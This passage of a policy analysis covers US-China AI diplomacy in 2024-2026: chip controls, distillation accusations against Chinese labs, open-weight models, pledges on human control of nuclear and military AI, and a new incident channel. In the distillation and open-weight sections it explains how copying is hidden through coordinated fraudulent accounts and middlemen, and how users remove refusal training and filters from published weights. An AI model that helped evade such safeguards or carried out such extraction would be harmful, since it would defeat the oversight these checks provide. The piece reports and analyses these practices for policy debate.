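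Washington has, however, traded its chip controls for other things. It eased limits on design software in return for magnets and approved sales of the H20 in return for a share of the revenue. Former American officials objected that this broke with the past practice of not bargaining over national security. The administration therefore can't easily tell Beijing that trading controls for safety is wrong in principle. Singer and Sheehan's objection is stronger than one based on principle because it concerns what the United States would get in return.

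### Leverage or pretext

Supporters say the controls help safety by giving American companies time. In a memo summarised by Domino Theory, Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and spend less time on safety, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also profit from a longer American lead. The lead only partly reduces the pressure to rush, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with each other.

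McGuire argues that a wider lead in AI would give the United States leverage, because China won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He thinks that if the gap became wide enough for American AI to frighten Beijing, China would have a reason to negotiate limits on both sides and to keep them. He therefore recommends a narrow dialogue on safety together with "maximum pressure" on chips. But a two-year lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits on itself. McGuire's own historical example supports a different conclusion, that a shared fright rather than American superiority changed minds on both sides. He says that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, though the United States had been well ahead for years.

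Others think the controls convince Beijing that safety is a pretext for holding China back. In response to Anthropic's memo, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, wrote that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks on safety harder. Beijing has some grounds for suspicion, since one declared aim of the controls is to slow China down.

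Tighter controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks a month after the October 2023 rule, and Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI three days after the November 2026 rule. Four years of controls also have not led China to accept a limit on its models. The suspicion may do more harm when either side has to disclose something in the talks. A Chinese laboratory that warned the Americans about a runaway AI agent might have to say which computers it was running on. The warning would also be evidence of a violation if those computers contained smuggled Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that anyone who used Ascend chips would be breaking American rules.

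## Copied models and open-weight models: the dispute over who may have powerful AI

Chip controls limit a Chinese company's computing power, but they don't stop it from learning from an American model over the internet. American companies and officials say Chinese developers do this on a huge scale. They also worry about developers who publish powerful models for anyone to download. These are separate complaints, since a developer can copy a model and keep the result private, or publish a model it didn't copy from a rival.

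### How distillation works and why it is hard to spot

Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at fixing faulty programs. It collects 100,000 of them, asks a stronger model to fix each one and explain the fix, and trains its own model to give the same answers. Asia Times compares this to a student who studies a brilliant teacher's answers and reasoning. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters, but it avoids much of the cost of teaching the skill from scratch.

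AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer would need false accounts or a middleman to reach them.

Copying is hard to identify from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which an accountant might also send. It looks like copying only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Middlemen hide this pattern by mixing the requests with those of ordinary customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Developers can also buy saved conversations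 from resellers without contacting the American company. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct extraction.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, counting each request and its reply as one exchange. In June, it alleged in a letter to two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table compares the number of exchanges alleged in Anthropic's two public reports.

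| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
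| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own and saved exchanges for training. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. If this is right, the practice sent Chinese security data to an American company, which gives Beijing its own reason to stop it.

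The US government made similar accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six developers, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused, and called distillation the core of their strategy. The advisory said the developers acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered the distillation. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

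The evidence of distillation is fairly good. Anthropic says it traced accounts through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Helen Toner, a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of it (Toner (2026)). The government's advisory is less reliable. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot exploited, although OpenAI published that model for anyone to download and use.

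It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part", whereas China's commerce ministry credits basic research and sustained investment. The number of exchanges can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show how much each one improved the final model.

### The Chinese replies and the American measures

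China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory in September as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, argues in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. Other critics see hypocrisy, since AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work (*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*). Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it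 of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The charge of hypocrisy weakens Anthropic's complaint about theft but does not address its argument about safety.

Washington's first measures were mild. The White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that these measures would worry Chinese laboratories. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that by June a panel of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

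In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order barring federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requiring them to remove any they have. The order, dated 24 July, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The stated concern was that federal data could end up in China, not that DeepSeek had copied American models. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) points out that there was no public sign that any of the 102 agencies used DeepSeek, so the practical effect may be small.

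China's commerce ministry described the order as a ban on Chinese companies' AI in general, though the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The ministry also condemned recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and threatened "all necessary measures" in response. In the same statement, it urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

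American companies have made copying harder. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. The September advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

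### Why open weights are hard to control

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. It loses this control when it publishes the weights. If Z.ai found that one of its open models helped people design pathogens, it could delete its copy and release a safer version, but everyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it and share it.

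Users can also remove the safeguards. During training, a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by training it further on examples in which it complies. The filters that check requests and answers on a company's servers are separate programs, so people who run the model themselves can leave them out.

The developer of an open model also can't see what people do with it. In May, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States had been using Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its filters blocked this kind of work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic says gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic would probably never have known about this if the researcher had run an open model on a private computer. But closed models can still be misused. The researcher had gained access from a country where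 Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used Claude to break into companies before Anthropic stopped them.

Distillation adds to the danger because the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The new developer can add its own safeguards, but users can remove them if the weights are public.

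A model's safeguards can also make it harder to copy. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable while preparing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Mythos at hacking, so blocking one source may only have slowed Z.ai down.

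### The case for openness

Clement Delangue's main example at the Security Council was the July attack on Hugging Face, when closed American models refused to help his team because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead used a Chinese open model, which Stanciuc (2026) identifies in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* as a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had adapted.

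Delangue gave another reason in an August interview reported by 国际在线's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026). He said any work on sensitive private data had to run on Hugging Face's own machines, which required an open model. He therefore opposed an American ban on Chinese models, saying it would weaken defenders.

Chinese state media gave the story a lot of attention. 国际在线, a state broadcaster's website, reported that Delangue had called the model a core tool in stopping the attack. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) describes a more modest role, saying the team used the model to analyse data from the hack. If the American accusations against Z.ai are true, the model may have learned some of its skills from American models like the ones that refused to help.

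Closed-model companies could solve part of Delangue's problem by relaxing their safeguards for defenders whose identities they have checked in advance. Anthropic recommends this kind of trusted access for advanced biology. Trusted access wouldn't help a team that couldn't send its data to another company, or one that hadn't applied before an attack began. Delangue's example is therefore good evidence that defenders need capable open models. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model, because the open model in his example was good enough even though open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Delangue also has a commercial interest, since his company hosts open models.

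Openness also lets outside researchers study a model without its owner's permission, and lets the American government test a Chinese model without Beijing's cooperation. Customers can run open models cheaply, and no government can switch off their copies. By contrast, in June Washington in effect cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026).

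### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the AI talks with China would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's announcement of the talks did not mention this aim or give any other details, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would rule out publishing the weights of any powerful model, because anyone, including terrorists, can download published weights.

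Beijing has reason to suspect a commercial motive. In July, Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. Washington was also considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Such restrictions would hurt Chinese companies in the open-weight market, where they are strongest.

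Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports cooperation on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But Cai warns that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats, and says that China wouldn't accept a framework that the United States defined alone. These objections don't rule out a narrow rule that binds both countries equally. Beijing may want one for its own reasons, given reports in July that it was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

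Neither government has published a proposal for a joint rule on release. A narrow one might work like this:

1. The governments agree on a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network unaided.
2. Each requires its own developers to test their most capable models for these abilities before publishing the weights. The tests include versions with the safeguards removed, since users could remove them too.
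3. Developers may publish any model that stays below the agreed danger level. They keep the others on their own servers and offer access to approved users, such as hospitals and security teams.
4. The governments review the danger level regularly, so that developers can publish a model later if defences have improved.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, already accepted part of this in the promise it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The rule would also be easier to check than most, because each government could download and test the other country's published models. But governments would discover a violation only after the weights were out, and developers outside the two countries could still publish whatever they liked.

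Such a rule would require copied and original models to pass the same tests, so adopting it would not require settling the argument about distillation. The United States would probably still want promises to stop the copying, and Beijing would be unlikely to give them while it denies the accusations.

Chinese developers would lose most from the rule, because they rely more on open release than their leading American rivals do. Nvidia, other American publishers of open models, and Hugging Face would also lose. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain, since their closed models would face fewer free competitors. The testing could also favour rich companies unless the rule exempted smaller models. Roytburg sees the same problem in the wider safety proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI.

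Countries without frontier models would become more dependent on services that a foreign company or government could cut off, which is close to the "denial of technology" that Pakistan warned about. To win their support, Washington and Beijing would have to guarantee continued access for approved foreign users, but an American guarantee would be hard to believe after the June embargo.

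## The 2024 Geneva talks and the pledges to keep humans in control of weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence pledge is the clearest promise about military AI that both governments confirm. A year earlier, at Woodside near San Francisco, the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), this was one of three main agreements at that summit, along with restoring contact between the two militaries and curbing Chinese exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

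### The meeting in Geneva

The talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day, 14 May 2024. Before the talks, an American official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation". The United States also wanted China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024).

The two governments published separate accounts afterwards. The White House released the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese account.

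| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
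| Main message | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI must be beneficial, safe and fair, with the UN as the main channel for governing it |
| Complaint | China's misuse of AI | American restrictions on Chinese AI |

The leadership of the Chinese delegation is better evidence of a difference between the two sides than the delegations' membership. The White House statement lists agencies without mentioning technical specialists, and China's team included two ministries that deal with technology, so membership alone doesn't show that the Americans sent experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. Geopolitechs notes that the foreign ministry's arms control department handles China's global negotiations on AI, but the department that manages relations with the United States led the team in Geneva. The newsletter concludes that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of that relationship, whereas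 Washington wanted a professional exchange about risk.

Experts from the two countries were similarly divided in the unofficial meetings that the newsletter's author attended. The Americans wanted to know whether China took seriously the danger that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about export controls and their country's right to develop AI. Some also doubted that the United States could regulate its own companies, since Congress had passed no law on AI and a new president could cancel Biden's executive order, as Trump later did.

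In Geneva, China tried to get the technology limits reversed and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Washington was unlikely to agree to joint research, which would have shared the kind of knowledge the limits were meant to protect. The meeting ended without a joint statement. Neither government listed a defence ministry among its participants, so the people who would have to carry out any promise about weapons apparently did not attend.

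### Why there was no second round

In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of the AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It never took place under Biden, and neither government seems to have explained why.

The American election is the most likely reason. It was ten weeks away, and Chinese officials had little to gain from negotiating with an administration that might soon be gone. Wider tensions may also have contributed. In July, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. The dispute over chips is a weaker explanation, because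 it hadn't prevented the first round.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi last met as presidents on 16 November 2024, during a Pacific summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

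China confirmed both points but gave the nuclear one more prominence. The foreign ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but leaves out the one on military AI. The military AI sentence appears in a supplementary account by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in nearly the same words as the American text.

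China had been reluctant. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing Beijing to accept such a statement, which unofficial talks had helped to prepare. A journalist asked Sullivan why China had agreed after refusing a similar text in Seoul two months earlier. Sullivan wouldn't speak for Beijing and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

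The commitment made in Lima was new for China, but the United States gave up little, since it had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calling strict human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear".

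### What the nuclear sentence leaves open

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on a system called nuclear command, control and communications. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Satellites and radars look for signs of an attack.
2. Analysts and computers combine the signals and judge whether the attack is real.
3. Military advisers tell the leader what is happening and what the options are.
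4. The leader decides.
5. The order travels to the crews, who check that it is genuine and launch the weapons.

The Lima sentence clearly covers only the fourth step. A government could use AI to detect missiles, assess the attack and recommend a response, and still truthfully say that a human made the decision. The broader American promise of 2022 covered all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. China may have found the Lima wording easier to accept because it was narrower.

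The earlier steps matter because leaders can only act on what they are told. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. If a program had combined the signals with other data and given his superiors a confident written assessment, they might have found it harder to doubt.

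Even a very accurate program for detecting attacks could mislead leaders. Suppose it catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, while the true chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. Over a million days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. But a frightened leader who had heard that the program was "99% accurate" might think the chance was 99%. This is especially important for China, because its leaders have to know whether an attack has begun to keep to their policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

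AI outside the command system can also make nuclear war more likely. If one country used it to track the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, that other country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and decide to fire early, even with humans in control on both sides. China has more reason to worry about this because its arsenal is smaller. RSIS cites estimates from early 2024 of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones.

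Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but the difference between a program that advises and one that decides may be a few lines of code or an order in a manual. A government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. It would also be reluctant to show them anything, because knowledge of how its command system works would help an enemy disable it. Even if the government showed them the real system, inspectors couldn't tell whether an officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation really exercises control.

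### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The evidence for this is what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day. As quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
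- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would violate the first version but probably not the others.

The Chinese account doesn't confirm any of the three. Xi's call for human control of AI doesn't mention the military, and Xinhua's Chinese-language report presents it as Xi's own view, not a joint conclusion. Xi had already made the point at the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua's report of that meeting.

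Bessent's account may still be accurate. China's UN ambassador had told the Security Council in September that humans should always make the final decision in military uses of AI, so Xi could have said something similar in private without changing Chinese policy. Summaries of such meetings also leave a lot out. But the two governments did not publish a shared sentence after Shenzhen, as they had about nuclear weapons after Lima. For now, the understanding rests on an American description of a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

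#### What counts as "major"

Exempting small actions makes sense. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Neither navy would give up these guns, so a rule that banned them would fail immediately.

The size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences. Shooting down one aircraft over the Taiwan Strait is a small operation that could start a war. A cyberattack on a port's computers could stop a country's fuel supply without explosives or soldiers. A commander could also divide a large attack into hundreds of small ones and let the software start each one by itself. A workable definition would probably need to list particular actions, such as any strike on the other country's territory or attack on its command systems.

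#### What "involved" requires

An officer might send out 50 drones to destroy every air-defence radar they find in a certain area over the next six hours. A human has chosen the mission, the area and the type of target, but the drones choose the individual targets, and one of them might mistake a civilian airport's radar for a military one. Whether the officer was "involved" in that strike depends on whether the rule is about the decision to launch the mission or the choice of each target.

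A strict rule would require a person to approve each target. A looser one would require someone to watch the drones and be able to call them back, which is impossible if the enemy jams the radio link. The loosest would require only the officer's original order, a standard that almost any weapon meets.

Under their existing policies, both governments could accept Bessent's wording and continue with most of what they are already developing. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China described such weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. To qualify, a weapon would have to operate without human control during the entire process and be impossible to stop once started.

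### The summits on military AI and the UN talks

Other governments have tried to write more precise rules, with uneven support from the United States and China. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. There, both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use. The United States launched its own declaration on military AI that year. More than 50 other governments had supported it by mid-2024, according to China-US Focus, but China declined.

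The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced the text that the journalist in Lima asked about. It called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. This was close to the American promise of 2022 and broader than the Lima sentence. The United States endorsed the text, but China did not. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

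The UN talks come closer to making law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, its members decided to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons.

Most governments wanted a binding agreement. Halfway through the conference, 98 supported one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. with a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" a text that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks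 on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

Bot Mutiny called this result a collapse, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as an opening. Both descriptions are defensible, because governments agreed for the first time to write rules but kept the power to make them ineffective. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

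In the same week, the Trump administration presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement in Shenzhen and resisted a binding version of a similar idea in Geneva. The two positions are compatible because an informal understanding with Xi leaves Washington free to decide what "involved" means, whereas a treaty would give other governments a say. China avoided most of the blame in Geneva, but its position there is weak evidence of which limits it would accept, because a consensus rule lets a government support a treaty in public while relying on others to block it.

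### Foundations or empty words

Sullivan defended the Lima statement as a beginning. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He thought the two countries could build on a simple principle. Such an agreement also lets officials who oppose a risky project inside either government point to their own president's promise.

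Sceptics can reply that the promise was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to launch its nuclear weapons. A promise is evidence of a government's intentions only if a government that planned to break it would have been less willing to make it. By this test, the Lima statement is believable but hardly raises *p*, the probability in the earlier payoff table that the other side will keep to limits it would gain from breaking.

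The Shenzhen understanding has the opposite problem. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and keep fighting when the enemy jams their communications, so each side has a military reason to give up human control. A promise to keep that control would be worth more than the nuclear promise, but harder to trust without a way to verify it.

The record since Lima only modestly supports Sullivan's view. He admitted at the time that he had no assurances from Trump's team, and the two governments didn't agree to resume talks on AI until May 2026. Shenzhen could count as the next step, since it extends the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to other military operations. But it doesn't obviously build on Lima, because it doesn't repeat Lima's wording and the two sides didn't publish the same text.

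The United States and China could bring Russia into their nuclear promise, which it has not joined. Britain and France made a similar promise alongside the United States in 2022. Washington and Beijing could also extend the promise to the steps before a leader's decision. For example, they could promise that no leader will receive an AI system's warning of an attack until a person has compared it with a second, independent source. Neither could verify that the other was complying, but each would want to comply for its own safety, and officers would know what the rule required of them. The understanding on other weapons first needs a sentence that Beijing is also willing to publish. Trump and Xi could agree on one when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

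## The 2026 Super Intelligence Dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen between May and November 2026. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel for AI incidents they had agreed on in September was open.

### What ended the two-year freeze

For most of Trump's first year back in office, official exchanges about AI were mainly arguments about chips. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written shortly before the May summit, suggests that Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic, changed this. Mythos was reportedly very good at finding software flaws and quickly turning them into working "exploit chains". It was a forerunner of Mythos 5, the model Washington embargoed in June.

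An exploit chain combines several flaws that may be of little use on their own. One flaw in a web browser might let an attacker run a program inside the browser, where it can't touch anything else. A second flaw lets the program out of the browser, and a third gives it control of the whole computer. Skilled people can take weeks or months to build such a chain. A model that built one in hours would let a small gang attack many targets before anyone repaired the flaws.

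Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers and a few vetted outsiders, because most of the flaws Mythos had found had not been fixed. Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the boards of companies that run critical systems to reassess the danger.

Restricting an American model helps only until someone else has an equivalent. Dario Amodei thought that China's best systems might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos, so Washington had perhaps a year before criminals could get similar abilities from a Chinese model. American companies would also lose time to their Chinese competitors if the United States reviewed its most powerful models before release and China did not.

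The timing fits this explanation. On 24 April, a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, including threats from non-state actors. In Geneva in 2024, American officials had complained about China's misuse of AI. Two years later they wanted help against hackers and terrorists, who threaten both countries, which was an easier request for Beijing to consider.

But the evidence that Mythos restarted the talks is circumstantial. Both governments had already said after their leaders met in Busan in 2025 that they would pursue cooperation on AI, and a summit gives officials a deadline even when no new model has alarmed them. Mythos probably explains the urgency and subject of the talks better than it explains the decision to hold them.

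According to Geopolitechs, Chinese analysts questioned American motives and doubted that American promises would last. They also feared that joint tests of models would be used to collect intelligence, and that a two-power arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. A dialogue with an alert line was easier to accept, partly because it does not open any Chinese model to inspection.

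### How each side described the summits

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Bessent says the talks will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security | The two sides held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
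| Washington, 24 September | The leaders agreed on an "SI Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and the name "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed on an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump speaks of "minimum guardrails", and Bessent of humans in military decisions | Xi calls for more coordination on AI's security risks and for human control |

China's foreign ministry confirmed the May agreement only on 19 May, after Trump had gone home, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House was more interested in trade. Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two governments' statements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (2026). Her list of American results includes aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade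 and investment, but no AI dialogue.

The New York meeting was the first session of the dialogue, though the first Chinese report did not make this clear. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a headline about AI but gives the subject only one sentence, after several on trade. Four days later, the commerce ministry called the meeting a first dialogue. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent focused on the alert channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

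#### "Exactly where it is"

Hours before he met Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't support his claim about China's position. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xi as proposing that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Xi also said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about export controls.

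According to the same Chinese account, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so at that point the only official description of Trump's private remarks on AI came from Beijing.

Trump's post is consistent with the summit's results if he meant that he wanted no new rules for American companies. Xi's wording implies a larger commitment, because two governments that want to prevent misuse together would eventually have to agree on what to forbid or test for. Washington has publicly agreed only to exchange views and warnings.

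#### The name "super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's statement the next day used "AI" throughout, as did its foreign ministry two days after that. After Shenzhen, Xinhua wrote "super intelligence" in English when it reported Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" when it reported Xi's. Beijing seems willing to attribute the term to Trump but not to adopt it.

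The disagreement could matter if the governments write formal rules for the channel, because the rules would have to define "SI incident". An official who used the researchers' meaning might conclude that the term covers only AI far beyond human ability, and so that no current model could cause such an incident. The Chinese wording and the administration's habit of calling all AI "SI" both suggest the wider meaning.

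### Whether the November round took place

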